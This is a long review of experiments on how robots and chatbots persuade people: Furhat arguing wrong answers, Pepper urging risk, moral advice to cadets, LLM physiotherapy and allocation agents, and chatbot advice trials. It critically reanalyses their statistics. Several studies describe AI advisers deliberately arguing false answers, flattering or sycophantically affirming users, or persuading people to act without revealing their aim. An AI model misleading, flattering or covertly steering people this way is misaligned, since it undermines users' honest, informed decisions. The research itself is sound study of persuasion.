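Two Swedish experiments show how much a robot can influence people by arguing. In *Sense and Sensibility*, González-Oliveras and colleagues had 40 high-school students discuss eight true-or-false statements about electric circuits with Furhat, a robot head with an animated face projected onto a mask. The students' teachers had already covered the topic. For each statement, the student chose an answer, the robot gave its own answer and four arguments for it, and the student answered again. The robot was right on six statements and deliberately wrong on two of the easiest.

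The published counts show how much the students' answers changed.

| Robot's position | Students right before the discussion | Students right after it |
|---|---|---|
| Right (six statements) | 146 of 240 answers (61%) | 229 of 240 answers (95%) |
| Wrong (two statements) | 45 of 80 answers (56%) | 11 of 80 answers (14%) |

Students disagreed with the robot 139 times and switched to its answer in 117 of those cases. Switching was often sensible, since the robot was usually right and gave correct explanations. But students also switched in 34 of the 45 disagreements where the robot was wrong.

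On four of the statements where the robot was right, the researchers varied how sure it seemed. To seem certain, the robot said "I'm convinced that it's true", spoke 10% faster than in the neutral version and looked straight at the student. To seem uncertain, it said it was "a little unsure", spoke more slowly, paused and tilted its head. When students disagreed with the robot on these statements, they switched to its answer in 94.4% of cases if it seemed certain, 82.6% if neutral and 71.4% if uncertain.

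These percentages are based on few disagreements (17 of 18, 19 of 23 and 10 of 14), so the gap between the certain and the uncertain robot is one refusal in 18 against four in 14. González-Oliveras and colleagues report a p-value of 0.001 from a model that adjusts for the students' ability and the difficulty of the questions. Fisher's exact test on the raw counts gives about 0.14. Confidence probably helps, as it does for human speakers, but this experiment is weak evidence for that. It is much better evidence that students will follow a robot that argues, even one that expresses doubt.

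In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026), the same team studied a single, longer argument. Twenty-two students from one class worked through a three-part geometry problem with Furhat. The last part needed a theorem they had recently learned, that an angle at the centre of a circle is twice the angle at its edge that spans the same arc. The robot claimed the central angle was four times as large. All but one of the students had stated the theorem or used the correct relation before the robot contradicted them, and the other student did so during the argument.

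The researchers tried to make the robot rely on its arguments alone. It presented itself as a peer, spoke in a neutral voice, showed little facial expression, and never claimed expertise or said that other students agreed with it. It made at most six assertions, some of them true but irrelevant (two angles in the diagram were equal) and some hardly arguments ("I remember, Y is four times angle a"). A hidden operator chose which of these prepared lines the robot said. Finally, the robot asked the student to choose between its solution and their own.

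Of the 22 students, 14 (64%) accepted the wrong solution, three as soon as the robot disagreed and eleven after a debate. With so few students, the true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 80%. Of the eleven who gave in during the debate, eight had already agreed with the robot in some form by its second main challenge.

Probably few of the fourteen were convinced. Even without flattery or claims of authority, some social pressure remains, because it is uncomfortable to keep contradicting someone who won't let a point go, and agreeing ended the conversation. The researchers accept that students may have gone along for this reason. Immediately afterwards, the eleven who gave in after debating trusted the robot's mathematics more, but their trust had dropped again about ten minutes later, when they answered a slightly different question. The researchers think the brief rise was the students'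 way of justifying having given in.

In both experiments, students who used chatbots more often tended to resist less. In the geometry study, those who thought they were good at mathematics tended to resist more. These correlations come from small samples, and the researchers looked at many other traits, so the results are best treated as ideas to test.

Furhat didn't express sympathy in either experiment, yet students changed most of the answers it disputed. They were answering questions of fact, where a confident objection is some evidence of a mistake. A robot that asks someone to drink water or exercise usually isn't correcting an error. The person already knows the facts but has to be willing to act, so the robot's expression of concern may matter more.

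### Encouragement and warnings

The balloon task measures behaviour that depends more on willingness than on knowledge. A player pumps up a balloon on a screen and earns a penny for each pump. They can collect the money at any point, but if the balloon bursts first, they lose what they have earned on it. In *The robot made me do it*, by Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues, 180 psychology undergraduates each played 30 balloons, either alone, beside a Pepper robot that gave the instructions and then kept quiet, or beside one that urged them on. If they stopped before 50 pumps or the balloon burst, the encouraging Pepper made remarks such as "Why did you stop pumping?"

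The median player with the encouraging robot pumped about 1.2 times as much as the median player alone, and burst 1.4 times as many balloons. The silent robot made almost no difference, so Pepper's presence alone doesn't explain the effect. People playing alone became more cautious after a balloon burst, while those with the encouraging robot kept playing as before.

The encouraged players also earned about 20% more. Each balloon could burst at any point up to 128 pumps with equal probability, so someone who plans to stop after n pumps can expect to earn

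n × (1 − n/128) pence.

That comes to 23 pence for 30 pumps and peaks at 32 pence for 64. Pepper was urging people towards a better strategy, so they may have followed its advice partly because doing so earned them more money.

Hanoch and colleagues overstate how certain the effect on pumping is. Their statistical model makes little allowance for some people pumping far more than others, and it puts the effect's standard error (the likely size of its random error) at 0.01. A later balloon experiment used a method that does allow for this and found standard errors of 0.06 to 0.08. The difference in earnings, which Hanoch and colleagues tested separately, is more convincing, with a p-value of 0.01 across the three groups.

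In the later experiment, *Robots to the rescue* (Gummerum, Hanoch and colleagues, 2025), 172 students played alone, with an encouraging Pepper, or with a Pepper that discouraged risk with remarks such as "I think you are risking too much". Discouraged players pumped about 37% less than those playing alone, with a range of 27% to 47%. Encouraged players pumped about as much as those playing alone, so the original effect of encouragement did not reappear. The data are compatible with at most an 8% increase.

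Gummerum and colleagues found no sign that encouragement affected risk-taking, even after accounting for a difference between the groups that could have hidden an effect. The students playing alone had described themselves as bigger risk-takers than the other groups did. Gummerum and colleagues also cite an experiment with on-screen characters that had the same result, in which discouragement reduced risk-taking and encouragement had no detectable effect. Players in the second Pepper experiment earned raffle tickets instead of cash, which may have made extra pumps less tempting.

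The discouraged players earned about 36% less than those playing alone, because the robot talked them out of risks that were worth taking. Its remark about risking too much could also sound a little like concern, as if it meant "I don't want you to lose your money". Students who had a better impression of the robot reduced their risk-taking more when it discouraged them. That may mean that a likeable robot gives more effective warnings, or that agreeable people both like robots and do as they are told. Gummerum and colleagues didn't vary how likeable the robot was, so their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

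### Moral advice followed by its opposite

A longer relationship with an adviser might make its influence last. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 American military cadets who had spent three months with an assistant in a command-and-control course. The assistant was a Furhat robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then had to choose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. The option that saved every civilian led to about six million deaths in total, and the one that saved every soldier led to about four million.

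Each cadet made a choice, read the assistant's advice to minimise total deaths, and chose again. Thirty of the 62 changed their answer, 20 of the 41 with a robot assistant and 10 of the 21 with a human one. These rates are nearly identical, but with groups this small the true difference could be about 25 percentage points in either direction.

The same assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths even if more soldiers died. Of the 30 people who had changed their answer, 28 changed it again, and 16 returned to their original answer. Tossell and colleagues call this a "moral rebound", in which people reassert their own values after going along with an adviser.

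It could equally be a second case of following advice. Every cadet received the second recommendation, so nobody knows how long the first shift would have lasted without it. Overall, 19 cadets finished with a choice that protected civilians more than their first one had, and only one finished with a choice that protected them less. A simple return to their own values would not explain why so many went past their starting point. The advice to protect civilians always came second, though, so it may have had more influence because it was more recent or because the cadets found it more persuasive.

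Some cadets said they didn't trust a computer's morals, and one who had a human adviser called him an idiot. But about half of each group had changed their choice in a hypothetical scenario involving millions of deaths after reading a recommendation that offered no sympathy. They changed their choices again just as easily. None of these studies measured whether a decision lasted for weeks.

### How much room is left for empathy

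To find out how much of a robot's influence comes from empathy, researchers need to compare what people do with no advice, with plain advice and with empathetic advice. Most of the studies in this section make one of these comparisons or none.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What they compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and Krämer | Touch during a request | The same request without touch |
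| Saunderson and Nejat, jelly beans | Ten persuasive strategies | One another |
| Saunderson and Nejat, authority | Pepper's role, rewards and penalties | One another |
| González-Oliveras and colleagues, circuits | Certainty, and whether the robot was right | Students' first answers and an earlier test |
| González-Oliveras and colleagues, geometry | Nothing | Students' own earlier reasoning |
| Hanoch and colleagues | Encouragement | A silent robot, and playing alone |
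| Gummerum and colleagues | Encouragement and discouragement | Playing alone |
| Tossell and colleagues | Robot or human adviser | Cadets' first choices |

Only the two balloon experiments included people who received no advice. Comparing people's answers before and after advice is a reasonable substitute when the change is very large, as it was with the circuits. Students would hardly have gone from 56% right to 14% just by rethinking two easy questions. The comparison is less reliable for the cadets, because being asked the same moral question three times encourages people to reconsider.

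The experiments on empathy have the opposite gap, because neither Langedijk and Ham nor Winkle and colleagues had a group that received no advice. If people would have done 15 wrist turns without a robot, as many as they did for the neutral Pepper, then the ten extra turns they did for the Pepper that showed goodwill account for all of its influence. If they would have done only 5, those ten turns account for half of its influence, and a designer could get a lot of the benefit from a robot with no social skills.

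Rough comparisons suggest that empathy isn't unusually powerful. The effect size (d) was about 1 for discouragement in the balloon task, about 0.85 for a pat on the hand and about 1.2 for Pepper's goodwill. These estimates come from different tasks and comparison groups, and their ranges overlap widely, so they can't be used to rank the methods. But they show that robots can have effects of this size without expressing concern.

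Empathy also can't add much where plain advice already persuades nearly everyone. When Furhat seemed certain about a circuit, the student held out in only one of 18 disagreements, so empathy could have changed only that one outcome. It could add more where about half of people refuse, as in the military study, or where people agree with the advice but don't act on it.

The balloon task would suit a direct test of whether expressing concern makes a robot's warnings more effective. One group would play alone, another would hear plain warnings from Pepper, and a third would hear the same warnings with some concern for the player. The speeches in the second and third groups would be equally long. If concern increased the effect of a plain warning by a quarter (an added effect of about d = 0.25), researchers would need around 250 people in each group to detect the increase reliably, more than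 four times as many as in any group in the two balloon experiments.

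## Language-model advisers that turn to empathy on their own

A researcher wrote Pepper's sympathetic lines before the wrist exercise, and a hidden operator chose when to play them. With a language model, nobody has to write the lines or time them. A designer who asks the model only to persuade someone can get an empathetic adviser without intending to.

Stephan Vonschallen and colleagues in Switzerland and Germany have studied such agents in a set of generated dialogues, a small trial with a talking robot, and an online experiment. They mainly wanted to find out what knowledge an agent needs to persuade people responsibly, and the evidence on empathy is mostly a by-product.

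### A patient who won't go to physiotherapy

In *Never say never*, Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues (2026) wrote four lines for an imaginary elderly patient and had ChatGPT-3.5 compose the robot's side of the conversation. Experiments with scripted robots instead fix what the robot says and observe how different people respond. In the four lines, the patient isn't in the mood for physiotherapy, still isn't up for it, then has a painful knee, and finally seems to have the flu. In the basic prompt, the researchers told the model that it was a social robot whose goal was to persuade, and that it was entering the patient's room to accompany them to the session. They didn't mention empathy. They generated 14 dialogues, most of them with some extra information in the prompt.

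The agent used empathy in all 14. It asked why the patient was reluctant and acknowledged their discomfort with lines such as "I'm sorry to hear that you're feeling under the weather". In 13, it also argued for physiotherapy by describing its benefits, for example that exercises could strengthen the muscles around the knee.

Almost anyone would say sorry to a person with the flu, so that line is weak evidence. The agent's earlier replies are better. In the first dialogue, when the patient had said only that they weren't in the mood, the agent answered that it was "completely normal to have days when you're not feeling up for it". The prompt may have encouraged this, though, because it offered the model four facial expressions to choose from, including sadness. The researchers also defined empathy broadly enough to include "I understand" and questions about the patient's reluctance, which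 a nurse might ask only to find out what was wrong.

How often models turn to empathy probably depends on the topic too. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations between users and five newer models, and had one of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label the persuasive techniques. The models appealed to logic in 69% of their turns when they hadn't been told to persuade, and in 77% when they had. Encouragement appeared in 20% of turns overall but in 53% of those about mental health. The physiotherapy dialogues, in which an ailing patient refuses treatment, are closer to the mental health conversations than to the ones about marketing or politics, so they can't show that language models generally resort to empathy when they have to persuade.

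Some of the agent's empathy also worked against its goal. One of its replies to the second refusal was "If you're not feeling ready for physiotherapy today, that's perfectly okay." In four dialogues the agent was already offering alternatives to the session by then, although physiotherapists and carers had told the researchers in earlier work that a robot should ideally try three times. When the person had the flu, the agent stopped persuading in every dialogue, as it should. Pepper's scripted goodwill never included permission to stop exercising. A generative agent that accepts someone's feelings may also accept their refusal, so its empathy could lower compliance.

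Extra information in the prompt changed the style of the messages more than the strategy. An agent told to be expressive showed more varied facial expressions and said it was excited to help. An agent told to be assertive said things like "Let's head out together, shall we?" If the prompt said the patient was 85, the agent might mention playing with grandchildren, and if it gave the time, the agent said good morning. Adding a paragraph on the benefits of physiotherapy made the arguments more detailed, but the agent argued from benefits even without it.

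These comparisons are shaky because the researchers generated each dialogue only once, and a model's replies vary from run to run. For instance, they report that only agents that knew the patient's age asked why when the patient first refused, and suggest that knowing the age made these agents more responsible. Yet the agent in the first dialogue, which knew nothing about the patient, responded to the first refusal by asking if the patient wanted to talk about what was bothering them. Two of the three agents that argued hardest for attending with a sore knee also knew the patient's age.

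Vonschallen and colleagues generated five of the dialogues 100 more times with the same model and with two others to check how stable they were. The wording overlapped a good deal, but their measure compares vocabulary. Two replies that both discuss a knee and a therapy session will share many words even if only one is sympathetic.

### How human judges rated the messages

In a second study, 27 adults in Switzerland read five of the dialogues and rated each of the agent's 25 messages for assertiveness, expressiveness and persuasiveness. For persuasiveness, they rated whether they would have been convinced in the patient's position. They did not rate empathy, so the study can't show whether the sympathetic messages were the convincing ones.

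When judges rated a message one standard deviation higher for assertiveness, they also rated it about 0.74 standard deviations higher for persuasiveness. The figure for expressiveness was 0.18. Telling the agent to have an expressive or assertive personality raised its persuasiveness by 0.29 standard deviations, and about four fifths of that increase came through higher assertiveness ratings. Giving it the patient's age and former job raised persuasiveness by 0.12 standard deviations. Adding information about the time of day and the benefits of physiotherapy made no reliable difference, perhaps because the model's training had already covered the benefits.

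The link with assertiveness is probably inflated. One of the four assertiveness questions asked whether the message was motivating, which is nearly the same as asking whether it was persuasive. The judges were also unlike the patient, since all 27 had had physiotherapy and 26 had liked it. The last message in each dialogue no longer tried to get the patient to the session, so a judge who found it convincing may have meant that they would have gone back to bed instead of attending.

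### A generative Pepper

In the pilot study reported in *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots* (Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues, 2025), 12 people discussed three decisions with a real Pepper robot connected to GPT-4 Turbo. They had to divide 100 Swiss francs among three fictional charities, 20 school lessons among five subjects, and 400 grams of food among five kinds of ingredient. After each initial allocation, Pepper argued for the option that had received the least, and the person could then change the allocation.

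This resource-allocation task suits generative agents because it works for a conversation of any length and records how much someone changes their allocation, as well as whether they change it. It is also a hard test in one respect, because the agent always promotes the option the person seems to like least.

People moved resources in the direction Pepper suggested in 22 of 36 attempts (61%). Of the twelve attempts for each decision, nine succeeded for the meal, seven for the lessons and six for the charities. Pepper's suggestions were small, such as another 10 francs or one or two more lessons.

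Pepper wasn't notably empathetic. It was prompted to give logical arguments, and it mostly gave short reasons along with compliments such as "That is a good question!" It complimented people whether or not they followed its suggestions, but a compliment doesn't show an understanding of how someone feels.

In interviews afterwards, most people described the robot as competent, pleasant or supportive. All 12 thought it would be more persuasive if it knew more about them. Five wanted it to be more forceful, while three were glad it didn't push. One said, "He spoke confidently, but the content still didn't convince me." Another found Pepper too robotic to be persuasive but had followed all three of its suggestions, another case in which someone's opinion of a robot didn't match their behavior.

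With only 12 people, the rate of 61% is very imprecise. Even if the 36 attempts were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 75%, and they aren't fully independent because each person faced three. We can't tell from the study why the meal went best, because it always came last, when people had got used to the robot and said they trusted it more. Pepper wore a jacket and glasses for some participants, and for some of those its prompt also mentioned the outfit, but the researchers rightly drew no statistical conclusions from groups of four.

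The experiment also had no group that did the task without a robot, and a larger sample wouldn't fix that. People who look again at an uneven allocation may even it out without any advice, and this would count as compliance because Pepper always argued for increasing the smallest share.

### Six hours of training

*Knowledge is power?* (Vonschallen, Thür and colleagues, 2026) moved the task online with an agent called Charlie. Charlie looked like Pepper and illustrated its messages with video clips of Pepper's gestures, but people typed to it, and GPT-4o-mini wrote its replies. People made decisions about fitness, nutrition and investment. The researchers chose these three topics from five because scripted messages had shifted people most on them in an earlier test.

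For fitness, a person divides six hours among cardio, strength and flexibility training. Suppose she gives cardio one hour, less than either of the others. Charlie argues for cardio, and she then makes her final choice. The researchers define persuasion as the amount she adds, divided by the most she could have added:

persuasion = (final − initial) / (maximum − initial)

If she raises cardio from one hour to five, the result is (5 − 1) / (6 − 1), or 80%. Raising it to two hours gives 20%, and dropping it altogether gives −20%. The scale isn't perfectly even, because one extra hour counts as 20% for someone who started with one hour but 25% for someone who started with two.

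People moved towards Charlie's suggestion in 46% of conversations. The average shift was 8.6%, or about 26 minutes for someone who began with one hour of cardio. As in the pilot, there was no group without an adviser, so some of the shift may just be people changing their minds on their own. The hours of exercise were also hypothetical, whereas some chatbot experiments used real money.

Of the 160 people who finished the study, the researchers excluded 47. They excluded 27 because Charlie had failed to talk to them or they had skipped the conversations. Another 15 showed several signs of carelessness, three were implausibly fast, and in two cases the person or the chatbot kept ignoring the instructions. 29% is a large share of the sample to lose, but the researchers had registered their quality checks in advance, and the exclusions were spread evenly across the versions of Charlie. The remaining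 113 people, most of them women and many of them psychology students, had 297 usable conversations.

### What the agent knew

The researchers varied the information in Charlie's prompt to test the knowledge-based persuasion model, which Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026) set out in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*. In this model, an agent's knowledge shapes what it says, which in turn shapes how people respond. The model distinguishes between the agent's knowledge of its own role and personality, of the user, and of the situation. It focuses on knowledge because researchers can control a generative agent's prompt but not its exact words.

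| What the prompt added | Average shift | Estimated total effect (standardised) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond role and task | 6.4% | |
| A personality (self-knowledge) | 10.3% | 0.52 (p = 0.10) |
| Facts about the person (user-knowledge) | 11.0% | 0.54 (p = 0.02) |
| Details of the options (context-knowledge) | 9.3% | 0.40 (p = 0.046) |

Facts about the person and details of the options both improved people's opinion of Charlie. People who thought better of Charlie also thought better of its messages, and their decisions shifted more after conversations in which they rated the messages higher. In the wrist exercise, by contrast, people's ratings of Pepper did not predict how much they exercised. One reason for the difference may be that Vonschallen and colleagues compared each person's ratings across three conversations, which removes the differences between generous and harsh raters.

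Only Charlie's knowledge was randomized, though, not what people thought of it. Someone already somewhat inclined to do more cardio would probably like an argument for cardio and also add an hour, even if liking the argument didn't cause the change.

The personality prompt told Charlie to be extraverted, conscientious, emotionally stable, expressive, and assertive but respectful. Its effect was not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that the prompt had no effect, because the estimate was almost as large as the one for facts about the person. The results also depend on how the researchers measured opinions. When they left out the questions about Charlie's gestures, the personality prompt had a significant direct effect on how much people moved, and the total effect of knowing the options was no longer quite significant. Vonschallen and colleagues treat most of their findings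 as preliminary, and we can't tell from the experiment which kind of knowledge matters most.

### Understanding and compliments

The main analysis left out the theory's middle step, what the agent says, because the researchers had no reliable way to measure it. However, they read and labeled 72 of the conversations, which came from 24 people. Charlie typically began a message by complimenting the person or expressing understanding of their choice, then argued for a change. Even without the personality prompt, it expressed understanding or interest in 31% of its messages without being asked to.

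The personality prompt raised this to 42%. That is the closest any of these studies came to varying an agent's empathy at random, but the prompt also increased compliments from 30% of messages to 41%, and direct proposals to change the allocation from 31% to 49%. If the prompt made Charlie more persuasive, any of these changes could be the reason.

The researchers then looked at whether people moved more when Charlie used a given kind of remark more often. Their model predicts that if every message in a conversation expressed understanding, people would rate the messages 1.4 points lower on a seven-point scale than if none did. They would also move about 8 percentage points less, although that difference wasn't significant (the range was from 17 points less to 1 point more). The same comparison for compliments predicts that people would rate the messages 1.5 points higher and move 12 percentage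 points more.

Vonschallen and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that empathy from a machine sounds insincere. But they also noticed that Charlie usually expressed understanding when someone resisted its suggestion and paid compliments when someone agreed. This could explain the whole pattern. Someone who says "I hate running" is told that this is completely understandable, and then adds no cardio because they hate running, not because of the sympathy. Sympathy offered mostly to people who already disagree will look unpersuasive even if it helps a little.

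The study also has smaller problems. The two people who labelled the messages disagreed most often about compliments and expressions of understanding (and about questions and suggestions), so helpful praise isn't clearly separated from unhelpful empathy. The p-values for compliments, printed as 0.002 and 0.003, should both be about 0.008 given the test statistics beside them. That is still below 0.05, but the researchers ran twelve such tests, and a strict correction would require a value below about 0.004.

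### The same reasons without the empathy

The physiotherapy agent used empathy in every dialogue, but the dialogues involved no people whose compliance could be measured. Charlie often expressed understanding, and people followed its advice almost half the time, but they might have followed it just as often without the expressions of understanding, because each conversation also contained reasons, compliments and specific proposals. The amount of information AI supplies is a serious rival explanation, since Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, traced AI's advantage over skilled human persuaders largely to this.

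The missing control is the same agent, told to give the same reasons without empathy. The closest comparison comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *Just the facts*, 1,297 people discussed a conspiracy belief with GPT-4 under eight sets of instructions. The conversations still weakened people's beliefs when the model offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade, but had no effect when it tried to persuade without any counterevidence. This suggests that reasons account for most of the effect when someone is wrong about a fact. It is weaker evidence about a patient who knows that physiotherapy helps but doesn't feel like going. The experiment also measured beliefs, not actions.

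Experimenters could build this control. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, wrote a series of prompts for GPT-4o-mini, the model behind Charlie, that ranged from avoiding emotional language to strongly prioritising emotional connection. Warmer prompts made its answers to counselling questions more empathetic, but also lowered its accuracy on a set of maths problems from 91.5% to 84.6%, so changing the tone can change the quality of the reasoning. Experimenters would therefore need to write the reasons first and give both agents the same list. They would also need to match the length of the messages, perhaps with neutral small talk like Pepper's remarks about cyclists, and ask people how well the agent had understood them, since Darwesh and colleagues' participants didn't notice the difference in tone.

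With the allocation task, such an experiment would need fairly few participants. In the online study, only about 13% of the variation in how far people moved came from lasting differences between them, so a person's second and third decisions add nearly as much information as decisions from new participants would. If each person made three decisions, about 165 people per version would be enough to reliably detect a small effect of empathy (d = 0.2), compared with about 390 if each person made one.

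## Chatbot experiments: what people think of the advice and what they then do

Experiments with text chatbots can be far larger than experiments with robots. One study of political persuasion had 76,977 participants, many times more than all the robot experiments described so far combined.

Samples like these would be ideal for testing empathy, but the large studies varied other things, such as how the chatbot argued, what it knew about the person, or whether people believed it was a machine. Only two of the studies below varied empathy. In one, people read imaginary conversations, and the other finished with 13 participants. The large studies are more useful for learning whether people who think well of a chatbot's advice then act on it.

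### Approval of empathetic replies

In *Emotional artificial intelligence*, Rohden and Espartel (2026) asked 579 people across three experiments to read a short exchange with a customer-service chatbot and imagine they were the customer. In the first experiment, the neutral chatbot answered a question about a parcel with "Type the number of your parcel", while the empathetic one began by saying that it hoped to help. In the other two, the customer was booking a restaurant table or a hotel room for a celebration, and the empathetic chatbot remarked on how well the choice suited the occasion before confirming it.

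In all three experiments, people were more satisfied with the empathetic chatbot and said they would be more likely to recommend the service. On a five-point scale, satisfaction rose by about 0.5 for the parcel (d about 0.7) and 0.3 for each booking (d about 0.35). For recommending the service, d was about 0.4 in each experiment. These are respectable effects for a sentence of extra text. But nobody had a real parcel or booked a real room, and the chatbot only carried out a request, so there was no advice for the customer to refuse. The hotel line, "I believe the suite is a great choice to celebrate this moment", is as much a compliment as an expression of empathy. It matters which of the two people liked, because in the conversations with Charlie, compliments went with larger shifts and expressions of understanding with smaller ones.

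Experts can be just as favourable towards AI advice. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), they ranked advice from language models above the most popular advice on Reddit, including for effectiveness and warmth. The researchers compared sources of advice without varying empathy, and they asked for judgements of the advice but did not measure whether anyone acted on it.

In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), the psychologist Daryl Cameron and the doctoral student Joshua Wenger describe experiments with empathetic replies written by people or by AI. Participants rated the AI's replies as more empathetic and said these made them feel more heard and cared for. The AI usually scored higher even when the human replies came from trained crisis responders. But when people could choose whose empathy to receive, they tended to pick the human. Cameron and Wenger call this the "AI empathy choice paradox".

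Wenger discusses the theory that people value human empathy because it takes effort, which shows them they are worth the trouble. But participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies. Perceived effort therefore can't explain the preference for humans, unless people were rating the AI as if it were human, which Wenger thinks is possible. The experiments varied whether a human or an AI offered empathy, but not how much empathy they offered. Choosing whom to hear from is also different from deciding whether to take advice. Still, if people's ratings of empathy don't predict whose empathy they choose, those ratings are unlikely to predict how much they will exercise.

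The preference for humans may not be fixed. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people chatted with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Emotional support from the chatbot shifted their preferences about whom to talk to, even when they hadn't chosen that support. The trial varied the topic of conversation, not the chatbot's empathy.

### Deciding what to do with £97

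Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, measured both what people thought of the advice and what they then did. They entered 423 people in a lottery for £97 and asked them how much they would keep and how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, some people discussed the question in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some didn't discuss it with anyone. The researchers told people truthfully who they would be talking to. They described the decision to the AI and told it to stay on topic, but did not ask it to persuade anyone or be empathetic.

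| Adviser | Average donation | Trustworthiness (1 to 7) | Adviser affirmed the person's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | £25.80 | 5.6 | 87% of conversations |
| Another participant | £28.30 | 4.4 | 47% of conversations |
| None | £30.40 | | |

People rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers (d between 0.9 and 1.0 for each), and said it had changed their minds slightly more. They also rated it as more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with their first idea and reassured them about it. But the donations did not differ reliably between the three groups.

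The human advisers set a low standard. They were ordinary participants who typed an average of 65 words per conversation, compared with the AI's 525. More than a third of the people they advised thought they were talking to an AI, but leaving those people out did not change the main results.

People who talked to the AI gave £4.60 less than people with no adviser. Allowing for chance, the true difference could be between about £10 less and £1 more, so the AI may have made people less generous. The comparison between AI and human advisers is more precise, because people in those groups named an amount before the conversation, and that amount accounted for about two thirds of the variation in what they finally gave. After adjusting for it, the difference between AI and human advice is probably no more than about £5 in either direction.

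Maier and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of adviser had similar effects because their recommendations were similar. When advisers named an amount, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90. The AI seems to have adapted its suggestions to the people it talked to. When the researchers asked the model for a decision outside a conversation, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In the chats, it usually affirmed what the person had in mind and never openly challenged it, which gave people little reason to change their minds, however much they trusted it.

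This doesn't fully explain why neither adviser raised donations above those of the no-advice group, since the advisers suggested larger amounts than people gave. Advisers named an amount in only about half of the conversations, perhaps mostly with people who were already generous. People with an adviser had also stated a preference before the conversation and may have been inclined to stick with it, while the no-advice group went straight to the final decision.

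Maier and colleagues did not vary empathy, but the AI's reassurance overlaps with empathy. The physiotherapy agent also gave reassurance when it told a reluctant patient that not being ready was perfectly okay. People who found their adviser more sycophantic were also less likely to think it was manipulating them (a correlation of about −0.4 for both AI and human advisers). A supportive adviser may therefore get good ratings partly by not trying to change people's plans.

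### Advice about people's own lives

Many people ask chatbots about their health, work and relationships. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, studied whether people act on such advice. A representative sample of 2,302 UK residents talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a personal issue, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked participants whether they had followed the advice.

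Of those who had discussed a personal issue, 75.6% said yes, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. The researchers also varied GPT-4o's prompt in three ways, but they did not vary empathy. Giving the model personal details about the user raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. Emphasising safety or asking for actionable advice made no reliable difference.

All of this is self-reported, and nobody checked whether a person who said they had started running had done so. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that people may misremember or want to give a good impression. People may also have counted changes they were planning anyway. GPT-4o made more suggestions to people who discussed personal issues than to those who discussed hobbies, so the first group had more chances to follow at least one.

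Following the advice doesn't seem to have done people much good. Straight after the conversation, those who had discussed a personal issue felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, and by the follow-up there was no difference. People who said they had followed the advice reported better well-being than people who hadn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something both follow advice and feel better.

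In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow the advice when GPT-4o had flattered them more. This resembles the result for Charlie's compliments and has the same weakness, since the researchers did not assign how much flattery each person received.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied empathy in a study of exercise coaching, *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*. They built three WhatsApp coaches on GPT-4o that asked the same questions and used the same method to draw up personal plans. They told one coach not to be empathetic and kept GPT-4o's usual manner for another. The third had extra software that looked for openings for empathy, such as "I could have done better", and chose a response based on how health professionals reply to such remarks. Each participant used all three coaches in turn, a week at a time, for six weeks. Participants chatted with the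 coach every two days and reported their own step counts.

People averaged 4,741 steps a day with the non-empathetic coach, 5,217 with the standard one and 4,885 with the empathetic one. These differences were not statistically significant, and people's ratings of the three coaches' empathy did not reliably differ either.

But the trend in people's intention to follow the advice was more favourable with the empathetic coach than with the non-empathetic one (p = 0.03). The difference was 0.011 points a day on a five-point scale, or nearly half a point over six weeks. Empathy seems mainly to have prevented a decline, because intention fell over time with the non-empathetic coach. (The paper prints that fall as 0.09 points a day, which would take the average rating below the bottom of the scale within six weeks, so the true figure is presumably 0.009.) This result is a hint at most, because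 Li and colleagues tested many outcomes and could analyse only 13 of their original 33 participants.

### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

The advisers in the lottery and in the Institute's trial had no particular choice to promote. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) told 19 language models to persuade people of a stance on one of 707 political issues, and randomly varied the strategy. In "deep canvassing", the chatbot drew out the person's views and listened to them before arguing. In the information strategy, it concentrated on facts and evidence. A basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as possible.

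On a scale from 0 to 100, the basic prompt moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with no persuasive conversation, and the information prompt moved them by 10.6. Deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic prompt. This is similar to the result of the field experiment on immigration, in which good listening by human canvassers made no difference to how well a story persuaded people.

Listening may have made the chatbots less persuasive because it left less room for evidence. Conversations lasted about seven turns, and a chatbot that used some of them to ask questions had fewer left to make its case. Across the strategies, each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. A chatbot that listened and still made as many claims might do as well as the others, or better. Hackenburg and colleagues did not vary empathy itself, and a chatbot can ask for someone's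 views on taxation without expressing any concern for that person.

They also measured only opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured action by giving 14,779 UK adults the chance to sign a real petition with their name and email address. Some had talked with an AI that tried to persuade them to sign, without revealing its aim, and others with an AI that discussed something neutral. The persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

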